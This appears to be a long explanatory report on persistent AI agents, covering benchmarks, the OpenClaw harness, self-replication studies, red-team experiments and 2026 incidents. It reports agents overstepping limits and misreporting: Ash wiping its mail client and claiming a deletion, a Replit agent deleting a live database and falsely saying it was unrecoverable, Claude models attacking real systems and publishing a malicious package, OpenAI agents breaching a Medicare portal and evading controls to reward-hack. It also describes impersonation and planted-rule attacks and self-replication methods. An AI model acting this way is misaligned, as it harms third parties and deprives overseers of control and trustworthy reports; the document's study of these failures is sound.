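| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Copilot Fusion | 71.2% of tasks solved | Snorkel AI |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% fully completed, 77.7% partial score | Snorkel AI |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline set | Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% partial score | Anthropic |

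Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same tasks as version 4.0 with corrected tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both solved 65.8% of them.

Agents have improved quickly at command-line work. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 44.5%, and Opus 5.5, released in September, scores 64.8%. Older versions of the test have become too easy. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) reported that no agent reached 65% on version 2.0, but Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* now shows Fable 5.1 at 91.4% on the revised version.

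However, scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench are not comparable. Fable 5 solved 33.8% of the tasks in version 3.0 and 44.5% in version 4.0, for which the developers removed eight tasks, repaired others and adjusted the time and computing power available. Results also differ between testers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, came first in Artificial Analysis' runs of version 4.0 with 67.2%, but Snorkel AI lists it at 60.9%. Differences in the harness or its settings could explain such a gap.

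Scores on desktop tasks depend heavily on whether they give credit for unfinished work. An OSWorld 2.0 task has 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent must pass all of them to complete it. If Opus 5 had a 78% chance of passing each checkpoint, independently of the others, it would complete a typical task about once in 900 attempts. It completes 44% of tasks, so its mistakes must be concentrated in some of them. Anthropic's table gives only partial-credit scores for OSWorld 2.1, so Fable 5.2's 89.3% does not mean that it completed 89.3% of the tasks.

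Agents can be faster than people at this work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, apparently counting partial credit, and took about 40 minutes per task in simulations of its response time.

When OSWorld 2.0 came out in June 2026, the best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* found that the agents of the time usually handled single clicks and commands well but lost track of the overall task. They forgot conditions in the instructions, missed emails that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors.

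Some of these failures would matter more outside a test. An agent that submits an expense claim for the wrong amount on OSWorld 2.0 fails a few checkpoints, and the researchers can start the next run from a clean copy of the machine. In a real office, the claim would go to an accountant, who may pay it.

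## What keeps an agent going after a conversation ends, and can it be copied?

Researchers can wipe an agent's machine once it finishes a benchmark task, but an agent that watches a shop's server overnight has to keep working after the last message. A language model can't do this alone, because it computes only when it receives input. Ordinary software has to stay on, store the agent's notes and call the model again at the right time.

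OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people install on their own computers, is a good example. The software changes quickly. Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the project's announcements, lists version 2026.11.3 as released on 10 November, with 2026.11.5 already in testing. OpenClaw's developers recently redesigned the part that wakes the agent.

### The Gateway and the workspace

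The part of OpenClaw that stays on is a daemon called the Gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, each host has one Gateway, which maintains the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. The owner can therefore give instructions from a phone, and the agent can message the owner first. If the Gateway crashes, the operating system's service manager can restart it. Phones and other computers can pair with the Gateway and give the agent access to their cameras, screen recordings and location, so an agent running on a server may be able to use the camera on its owner's phone.

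The Gateway also contains the scheduler. OpenClaw's *How automations work* stresses that scheduled jobs run inside the Gateway, not the model. The Gateway stores them in a database on disk, so they survive a restart, but no job can start while the Gateway is off.

The agent's character, instructions and memory are text files in a directory called the workspace, which OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes as the agent's home. The main ones are:

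| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `SOUL.md` | Persona, tone and boundaries |
| `AGENTS.md` | Operating instructions, including how to use memory |
| `IDENTITY.md` | The agent's name, manner and emoji |
| `USER.md` | The owner's preferences, relationships and current projects |
| `MEMORY.md` | Lasting facts and decisions |
| `memory/` plus a date | Detailed notes for one day |

The harness copies most of these files into the model's input at the start of a session. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a university research group's guide to the system, points out that the agent therefore does not choose to read its instructions. By default, OpenClaw includes at most 20,000 characters of any one file and 60,000 characters in total, so a rule in an overlong file may never reach the model, even though the owner can see it on disk.

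OpenClaw's *Memory overview* explains that the model remembers only what gets saved to disk and has "no hidden state". A background job called "dreaming" regularly scores recent notes and moves the best candidates into `MEMORY.md`. To qualify, a note must have come up often enough and in enough different searches. This favours facts the agent uses every week over ones that matter once a year, such as a certificate's expiry date. For exact dates, OpenClaw recommends a scheduled job instead.

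### One night at the shop

Suppose the shop's owner has installed OpenClaw on the server. Setup creates a job called "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes by default. Earlier versions called this a heartbeat and kept its checklist in `HEARTBEAT.md`. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that the check is now an ordinary job that the owner can edit or delete. Its checklist is now in the job's "scratch", a private note in the Gateway's database, and OpenClaw no longer reads `HEARTBEAT.md` when it runs. The owner's checklist asks the agent to load the front page, check the free disk space, and send a message only if something needs attention.

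1. At 2:30 a.m. the job comes due. The Gateway queues it and waits until the agent's main conversation is idle.
2. The harness builds the model's input from the workspace files, the conversation so far, the job's prompt and the checklist.
3. The model calls a tool that requests the front page. The request fails. The model tries again, and the page loads normally.
4. The model calls another tool to add a line to the day's notes: "02:30 front page failed once, fine on retry."
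5. The disk has plenty of space, so the model answers `NO_REPLY`, and the Gateway sends the owner nothing.

At 4:00 a.m. the agent reaches its daily reset. By default, the first message after that time starts a new session, according to OpenClaw. At 8:00 the owner writes that two customers could not open the shop during the night. The context window no longer contains the 2:30 check, and every check since has gone well. But OpenClaw recommends that the agent read the notes for today and yesterday when a session starts, so the model can find the line about the failed request. Without that line, the agent would have to search the server's logs for a single error that might not have been recorded.

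An agent that wakes every 30 minutes to run a check does so 48 times a day. If each check reads 5,000 tokens, for example, the agent reads 240,000 tokens a day even when it has nothing to do. The real figure depends mostly on the files and the conversation. A workspace that fills the 60,000-character limit would add 15,000 tokens to each check, at roughly four characters per token, or 720,000 a day. The owner can reduce this by limiting the checks to certain hours. OpenClaw also skips the check if the checklist is explicitly empty, but still runs it if there is no checklist.

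"Heartbeat" is an odd name for this timed check, because an agent can still answer messages after its owner deletes the check, whereas an animal dies when its heart stops. The check gives the agent something closer to the lasting agenda that Franklin's definition requires.

### What survives an interruption?

How much of the agent survives depends on what happens to it.

| | New session | Gateway restarts | Someone copies the workspace to a new machine |
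|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace files | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Earlier conversations | On disk, but not in the model's input | Kept | Left behind unless copied separately |
| Scheduled jobs and checklists | Kept | Kept | Left behind |
| Passwords and access keys | Kept | Kept | Left behind |

When the owner continues an old session, OpenClaw rebuilds the model's input from a saved record of the conversation, including the tool calls, according to its documentation. A restarted Quine agent has less to go on, because Quine's `exec` clears the conversation and passes on only a short note. But OpenClaw's record doesn't bring back anything that was running. If the power failed while the agent was exporting the order database, the record would contain the export command but not how many orders had been exported.

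An agent loses information in long conversations even without a power cut. Before OpenClaw replaces an old part of the conversation with a summary, it runs an extra turn, hidden from the owner, that prompts the model to save anything important. The model has to predict what will matter later. OpenClaw advises owners to check the saved notes if they need to be sure the agent kept a particular fact.

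Scheduled work can also stop halfway. OpenClaw's *Release notes* say that since version 2026.9.2, some interrupted tasks resume after a restart. If a restart interrupts a time-scheduled agent job before it has delivered its result, the job normally gets one new attempt, with an instruction to work out what the first attempt did. OpenClaw doesn't guarantee that each action happens exactly once. If the agent refunded a customer just before the restart and the second attempt doesn't check the payment records, the customer may be refunded twice. OpenClaw doesn't automatically retry jobs that are plain commands or scripts, because they have no model to check what was already done.

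### Jobs that outlast their purpose

An owner can create a lasting job without writing a schedule. If the owner keeps asking for the same thing, such as a comparison of the stock list with the supplier's, OpenClaw's instructions tell the agent to offer to schedule it. The agent states the time and task in plain words and creates the job only if the owner agrees. It then runs the job once as a test and removes it if the test fails.

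From then on, the job doesn't need the conversation that produced it. According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, a job can use the main conversation, start with an empty one each time, read the end of the conversation that created it, or keep a separate conversation that grows from run to run. Starting with an empty conversation suits routine chores, but the model then has no record of why the job exists unless the job's prompt explains it.

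OpenClaw deletes a one-off job after it succeeds, but a recurring job continues until somebody removes it. If the owner asks the agent to check a supplier's website every hour for a certain mug, the job can continue long after the mugs have arrived. The agent can remove its own job, but the model has to recognise from its input that the job is no longer needed.

Permissions can last as long as the job does. When a scheduled run needs approval for a command, OpenClaw prompts the owner and waits. If the owner chooses "Always allow", later runs can use that permission without another prompt, so one approval can cover months of unattended runs. However, a job that an agent creates can use only the tools the agent had when it created the job, and the agent can't add to that list later.

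OpenClaw activates new jobs immediately instead of leaving them switched off until a second approval. Its developers reason that an active job that fails will record the error and notify its owner, while nothing monitors a job that is switched off. This reasoning is sound for jobs that fail, but it doesn't cover a job that runs without error and does something the owner no longer wants.

### Whose machine has to stay on?

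The large laboratories sell agents with many of the same parts, but of the three that Li and colleagues compared, only Claude Code fully supported scheduled starts. The products also store memory differently. OpenClaw can import notes from other agents, and its instructions list where to find them. Codex keeps one set of consolidated memory files for each user, while Claude Code keeps a separate directory of notes for each project. A lesson that Claude Code saves while repairing the shop's website may therefore be missing when the owner uses it for the accounts. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, Hermes Agent, which Chen and Chen judged to have no body, doesn't add a fact saved during a conversation to its standing instructions until the next session.

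A bigger difference is who runs the host. An OpenClaw agent on the shop's own server stops when the server does. Claude Code's browser version runs on Anthropic's machines, so the work depends on Anthropic's service and the owner's account with it rather than on the owner's computer. Most OpenClaw owners also depend partly on a company, because they connect the agent to a model on a company's servers.

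### Is it still the same agent?

Suppose the shop's owner switches OpenClaw to a model from another company but keeps the same workspace. A month later, the owner copies the workspace to a second server. Whether there is still one agent, and whether it is the original, depends on what you count as the agent.

| The agent is... | After the model changes | After the files are copied |
|---|---|---|
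| The weights | A different agent | The same agent on both servers, and in every other product that uses the model |
| The process | The same agent until the Gateway restarts | Two agents |
| The memory files | The same agent | Two agents with one past |
| The account | The same agent | One agent if both servers use the same access keys |

It is hard to identify an agent with its weights, even though they do the work that looks most like thinking, because the model can change from one job to the next. OpenClaw recommends cheaper models for routine jobs, and a job can switch to a fallback model when its first choice fails. If the weights were the agent, one agent might check the website at 2:30 and another answer the owner at 8:00, with both writing in the same notebook. Hermes treats the model as a replaceable part. Its scheduled jobs change models along with the main agent unless the owner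 fixes a job to a particular one, according to Nous Research. A change of weights can still matter a great deal to the owner, because a new model may follow a rule in `AGENTS.md` that the old one often ignored.

Ke defined an agent in Quine as a process. This suits an administrator who wants to know which program to stop, but it means that every software update that restarts the Gateway ends one agent and starts another, even though the owner sees no difference.

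Identifying an agent by its memory files comes closest to how an owner would talk. If the agent knows the supplier's name and remembers last week's broken checkout page, the owner will probably call it the same agent whatever model it uses. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* also places identity in stored state. Copying creates a logical problem for this view. If two copies are each the same agent as the original, they must be the same agent as each other, yet by the next morning one may have a note about a refund that the other lacks. They can't both be the earlier agent, even if their memories give them equally good claims to its past.

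Software agents' memories can be combined, a complication that does not arise for people. OpenClaw suggests keeping the workspace in Git, so the owner could later merge the two sets of notes. The merged agent would have notes of answering customers on two servers at the same minute. The owner could also import Claude Code's notes into OpenClaw, which stores them in a separate folder and lets the agent search them. Few people would say this had turned the OpenClaw agent into the Claude Code one, so having another agent's memories is not enough to make an agent the same as the other.

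The shop's payment company treats whoever presents the shop's access key as the agent. OpenClaw keeps credentials outside the workspace and warns owners not to store them there, so an agent running from a copied workspace would remember the shop's customers but could not refund them until somebody supplied a key. The copy also lacks the schedule, so the agent would not check the website. The account is a good basis for deciding who must pay for 500 mugs, but not for identifying the agent, because the owner and the shop's other programs may use it too.

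Owners can choose among these answers based on what they need. To predict what the agent will do tonight, they need to know the model and the files, and to stop it, they need to find the process and the schedule. Asking the agent what it is won't show which answer is right, because its reply depends on its training, as Hao and Ho showed.

### Can an agent copy itself?

A workspace is a small collection of text files, so any agent with a shell and somewhere to put them can copy it. The copy still needs a harness, a model and permission to use that model. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can cut off both the original and the copy by cancelling the account they share.

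Evaluations of self-replication therefore apply a stricter standard. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision, including the weights, the application code and the software needed to run them. In one of its tests, the agent must keep a service running under changing demand, which could give it a reason to add copies. In another, an automated process also regularly shuts down parts of the service to free resources, and the test examines whether the agent copies itself in response.

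Most other evaluations measure ability. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It was good at separate steps, such as renting cloud computers, but the models had more difficulty with identity checks and lasting installations. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

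A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, reported that agents had made complete copies of themselves. Each agent had to break into a vulnerable machine over a network, then start a working model there with a copy of the agent's harness and prompt. Each target had one of four kinds of web application flaw.

| Model in control | Success rate | Weights it copied |
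|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19% | Qwen |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | Qwen |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | Qwen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | Qwen |

Two older models did much worse. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and GPT-5 in none. The smaller Qwen model, which fits on a single data-centre graphics processor, matched GPT-5.4. A successful copy could also attack another machine and make a further copy.

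The last column affects how to interpret the 81%. Qwen's weights are available to anyone, so the Qwen agents could copy themselves in full. Opus 4.6 runs on its developer's servers, and in this test it installed Qwen with a copy of the harness and prompt. This counts as copying the agent and giving it a new model if an agent is its files, but not as copying itself if an agent is its weights. Either way, somebody has to deal with a program that can spread, but installing another company's free model doesn't show that an agent can steal its own weights.

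In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a related prototype from researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions. It combined a harness with open-weight models, which it ran on the graphics processors of the computers it entered. This means the program doesn't depend on a company's service, but it also restricts where the program can run, because few machines have suitable processors.

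### Copies without a data centre

The newest study, Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), tested whether models could use much cheaper machines, including household devices such as television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters, small by current standards, got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models, from GLM-5.2 upward, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests.

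*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports a test in which GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices on a simulated network in four of five trials. In another part of the study, the researchers connected 15 television boxes costing about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 200-token tool call takes about eight and a half minutes.

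Zhou and Freeman expect such a program to be slow too, with a doubling time of days, but hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. Even if the number of copies doubled only every three days, the program would spread from one device to about 1,000 in a month, as long as it kept finding devices it could enter.

Finding them was easier in the tests than it would often be in practice. The simulated devices did not ask for a password on the connection that the agent used, so Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper limit. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) say that the experiments do not show self-replication, because the controlling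 model ran somewhere else.

This objection is right about what the tests showed. A large model that directs the copying from another computer has not moved into a television box, and the study says that there is not yet "a full rogue replicator". The objection is weaker against the study's forecast. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small programs carrying their own weights may become possible soon afterwards.

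Cheap hardware also limits how capable a model it can run. Saxton put a one-billion-parameter model on the small computer with 4 GB of memory that controls the lights at home, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices. The model followed the rules and correctly turned "about a third" into 33, but then switched on a garage light that was not on the list. One evening with one very small model is little evidence about models nine or thirty times its size. But a program that spreads on its own must complete a long series of steps correctly on each new device. If it gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it succeeds in only about 36% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 82%, so a modest gain in reliability could turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

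## What has happened when agents were given persistent access?

The best evidence on self-replication comes from machines that researchers had set up for agents to break into. More ordinary problems are easier to find outside such tests, because people have given agents persistent access to real mailboxes, servers and chat groups and then had to fix the problems the agents caused.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

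*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from February 2026, in which a team led from Northeastern University in Boston ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock on virtual machines, each with 20 gigabytes of permanent storage. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Both companies have since released stronger models.

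The agents could run any shell command, and some had administrator rights. They could also edit any file in their workspaces, including their own instructions. They had email accounts and used Discord, a chat service where their owners and other people could message them. OpenClaw's developers advise against sharing an agent among several people or letting strangers message it directly, but the team did not follow this advice. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to trick, overload or break them.

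The agents acted less independently than their tools allowed. They rarely used OpenClaw's scheduler unless an owner told them to, and many scheduled jobs failed to run until a software update on 10 February. Even simple instructions took days to get right. When the team told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it answered the same messages repeatedly because the instruction had no stopping condition. The team eventually restricted it to unread mail.

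### The email that stayed on the server

Ash belonged to a researcher named Chris. Natalie, another member of the team, wanted to see how Ash would handle a secret from someone who was not its owner.

1. Natalie asked Ash whether it could keep a secret, and Ash agreed. The secret was a made-up password, which she sent by email.
2. Ash announced that it would reply by email only, but posted the reply on a public Discord channel. People there could now see that a secret existed, though not what it was.
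3. Natalie asked Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, and she kept pushing when it offered half-measures.
4. Ash raised the possibility of resetting its whole email setup, which it called a "nuclear" solution. Natalie approved. Ash asked her to confirm, and she approved again.
5. Ash wiped its mail client, the local software it used to read and send email, and reported that it had reset the account and deleted the secret.

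Chris found the email still in the mailbox on the servers of Proton, the email provider. Ash had destroyed only its own access to mail. Chris wrote, "You broke my toy," and had to reinstall the software by hand.

Ash's command worked, but on the wrong computer. Ash could have discovered the mistake by checking the mailbox, but it had just removed its usual way of doing so. Shapira and colleagues point out that nobody needed to delete anything, because Natalie could have changed the password. They compare the failure to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI about working out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. Rodney, the 1990s softbot, had a formal description of what each of its commands did, while Ash had only the model's general knowledge of email.

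Ash did ask for confirmation before wiping anything, which is usually good practice. But it asked Natalie, and the mail client was not hers.

The next day Ash posted about the incident on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and presented the reset as a success. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials.

### Scripts without an end

Another experiment tested whether a stranger could get an agent to waste its owner's computing resources. A researcher who did not own Ash first asked it to check its files for recent changes and keep checking until it found none. Ash checked for about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped.

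The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor that file in case it went out of date. Ash wrote two shell scripts that looped forever, one to update the file and one to watch it. It started both in the background and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to find and kill later, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

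The difference is probably that the first request had a built-in stopping point, while the second had none and Ash never asked for one. Also, once the model had started the background processes, it had nothing more to do in the conversation, but the processes would have run on Chris's server until somebody killed them.

In a third attempt, the researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux on Discord. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash correctly diagnosed the mistake but did nothing about it. Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. An agent that can exist in several copies has some reason to consider that possibility, but checking which account had posted the messages would have settled the matter.

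The last attempt came closest to producing an endless conversation. The researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages and ask a further question each time. They did this for about an hour. In that time, they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux created a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. Both agents then removed their scheduled jobs without help.

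People also misjudged the agents. The idea for these tests came from an earlier exchange between two agents that looked like an endless loop. Flux's owner panicked and took Flux down, but it later turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep the agents talking.

Natalie asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to remember all their conversations with her, and each created a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes. After the tenth, the mail server stopped working. Neither agent had told its owner, Andy, that a stranger was filling up his storage.

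### Whose orders count?

OpenClaw's instructions name an agent's owner, but the model receives the owner's messages and everyone else's as text in the same context window. The agents often obeyed whoever was talking to them. Doug and Mira, for example, listed, created and transferred files for Natalie, although their owner was Andy and she gave no reason related to him.

A researcher named Aditya got more information from Ash by inventing a deadline. He complained about a lost message, accused Ash of breaching his privacy, and then asked for a table of all recent emails so that he could look for his own. Ash gave him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for their contents as well, Ash gave him the full text of nine unrelated emails.

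The agent Jarvis refused a request for the social security number in an email, but when asked for the email itself, it sent the full text, including that number, a bank account number and medical details. It had reacted to the wording of the request without accounting for the information it would disclose.

One researcher impersonated someone by changing their Discord display name to "Chris", then asked Ash for privileged actions. In the channel they had already been using, Ash refused because it detected that the account number had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted the researcher as Chris. On the researcher's orders, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, persona and tool settings, and gave the researcher administrative control.

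Ash could therefore check an identity, but did so only when its context window contained a reason for suspicion. Permanent memory is little help unless the agent records such reasons in it.

After the two weeks, Natalie used the same disguise to get Ash to send all its email contacts a defamatory warning about an invented emergency. Within minutes, other participants were asking her about the message, which nobody could take back. In another case, Ash followed rules that a researcher had planted in a shared document and removed people from the chat server.

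Agents could be manipulated through guilt as well as through disguise. Ash had published a post that named six researchers without their permission. When Alex, one of the six, objected, Ash offered to remove his name. He rejected the offer, and Ash made increasingly large concessions. It deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files and finally agreed to leave the server, though it had no means of doing so. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, then responded to the next person who wrote. It could not stop responding because the harness calls the model whenever a message arrives. Chris ended the episode by telling Ash that the server belonged to it and that it should stay.

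Some failures had causes beyond the agent and the people around it. Quinn's answers about a jailed Hong Kong newspaper owner, and about research on censorship in Chinese models, broke off partway through with "unknown error". Shapira and colleagues attribute this to Moonshot, which ran the model. Even an owner who controls the host, the harness and the files can depend on a company that is able to cut off the model's answers.

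### When the agents refused

The same agents resisted other attacks. A researcher tried to get one to broadcast a fake system update that would have told other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address. The harmful part was encoded, but the agent decoded it, described it as an attempt to steal data and refused. It also refused when the instructions came in an image, and when the researcher disguised requests as configuration commands in more than 14 variations.

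Ash, which had given away 124 email records, refused to forge the sender's address on an email. Natalie described the request as a challenge, an exercise and an experiment without a victim, and Ash refused each time. Jarvis had leaked a bank account number but refused to alter one. Aditya pointed out that Jarvis could edit the emails directly, since it had access to the storage where the mail software kept them, but Jarvis insisted on using the software's normal interface.

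Two of the successes look weaker on inspection. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents correctly treated the email as a trick. But they confirmed this by asking through Andy's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story had been true, so the answer was not independent evidence.

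Later, Doug noticed that Natalie had made the same suspicious request to both agents, and it warned Mira, which had complied. Mira thanked Doug and said it would stop granting such requests. The researchers could not find this new rule in Mira's memory files, so it may have lasted only as long as the conversation. Doug also taught Mira how to download research papers, and when Doug's method failed on Mira's machine, the two worked out why.

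Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example of each. They did not try to measure how often the failures happen. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the paper does not record every unsuccessful attempt. The closest it comes to giving a rate is reporting that Ash refused to follow the planted rules about half the time. The researcher then reworded the rules until Ash complied.

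The study also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how the same agents would have done with fewer permissions, or how a human assistant would have handled twenty people who had prepared tricks. Ash, which ran on Kimi, appears in most of the serious cases, but different people attacked different agents in different ways, so this is poor evidence that Claude is safer. The researchers describe the system as an early version. Someone who installs OpenClaw today and is the only person who can message it faces few of these attacks, though an owner can make a request with no stopping point as easily as a stranger can.

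### A lost database and a vanishing inbox

Agents have deleted users' data without any attacker being involved. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin described on social media how a coding agent from Replit had deleted his project's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. After the deletion, it falsely told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it with an ordinary rollback. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

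Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported a similar loss in February 2026. Her OpenClaw agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, so she let it suggest deletions in her real one and told it to wait for her approval before acting. By her account, the real inbox was so much larger that the harness summarised the conversation to make room in the context window. The summary left out the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting mail. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

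Lemkin and Yue both gave clear instructions. Lemkin's agent ignored his, while Yue's instruction was no longer in the model's input. An owner who sees only the missing mail cannot tell which failure occurred, and repeating the instruction more firmly would not help in either case.

### Claude on the real internet

The incidents that the large AI companies disclosed in 2026 involved more capable agents and other people's computers. Unlike an OpenClaw agent, these agents did not have an owner's standing permission, but they worked for hours or days on a single task, with access that their developers had not intended or had not limited enough.

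Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a fuller assessment on 9 September added a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computer. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack, and the models ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public products.

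In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet early in the run. It spent most of the run trying to open the accounts it needed to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. At one stage it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. After it published the package, fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic thinks all of them belonged to security companies, which install new packages in sandboxes to inspect them. One machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The model was preparing another when its time ran out.

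In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic at first took these statements largely at face value. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures and suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) reports that security experts replied that the larger lesson was about organisations' own controls over such systems.

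By September, Anthropic had changed its explanation. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now blamed two faults in the models as well as the faulty setup. It called one "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and the other "recklessness", meaning that the model is willing to continue a task even when this could cause harm.

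Several experiments support the change. In one, Anthropic showed the tool results from the run, one at a time, to fresh instances of Mythos 5. They classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems, whereas the model had clearly done so in about 1% of cases during the run. The same model could therefore tell from the results that the systems were real when it had no plan under way.

Anthropic also restarted the run from chosen points with altered evidence. Adding stronger signs of a real target just before the model committed to the PyPI plan raised the share of continuations in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead with the plan in about 45% of continuations, with or without the stronger signs. If it had merely misread its surroundings, better evidence should have changed what it did. Only an explicit statement that the machine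 was on the public internet stopped it from uploading by the original route, and in 22% of those continuations it then searched for a simulated way to upload the package.

A reminder to stay within the task worked best when it was fresh.

| Model turns since the reminder | Continuations in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

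Three more turns of the model's own activity cancelled more than half of the effect. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a sentence at the start of a long session. However, the experiments have a weakness: each restart kept the earlier part of the run, and a model that sees its own past misconduct may be more likely to continue it.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack it because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked the company in four separate runs, and it downloaded user data and deleted records. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but in most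 restarts from nearby points it carried on. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and found no way to do so.

Anthropic maintains, correctly, that none of this would have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as planned. The lack of isolation explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they kept attacking them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet, during tests for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

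Anthropic also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The evaluation group METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. An agent from another company had already broken into a government website during what appears to have been office work.

### The Medicare portal

Someone at OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from Australia's health statistics institute. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

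OpenAI told the government that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or set up a way to get back in. The government's announcement confirmed that the agent had reached both public and non-public files, as reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

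The agent could have done this without misreading anything. Some of the data it was looking for was not public, and it treated getting access as part of the research problem. According to Information Age, it also lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The published documents do not include its full instructions, so nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether a clearer request would have stopped it.

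The delay angered the Australian government most. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past runs, but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government was also slow. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tips from the public, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it.

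### Agents that would not give up

A month after the Medicare breach, OpenAI's agents caused a larger incident. During internal cybersecurity tests in July, they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this partly to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by means its developers did not intend.

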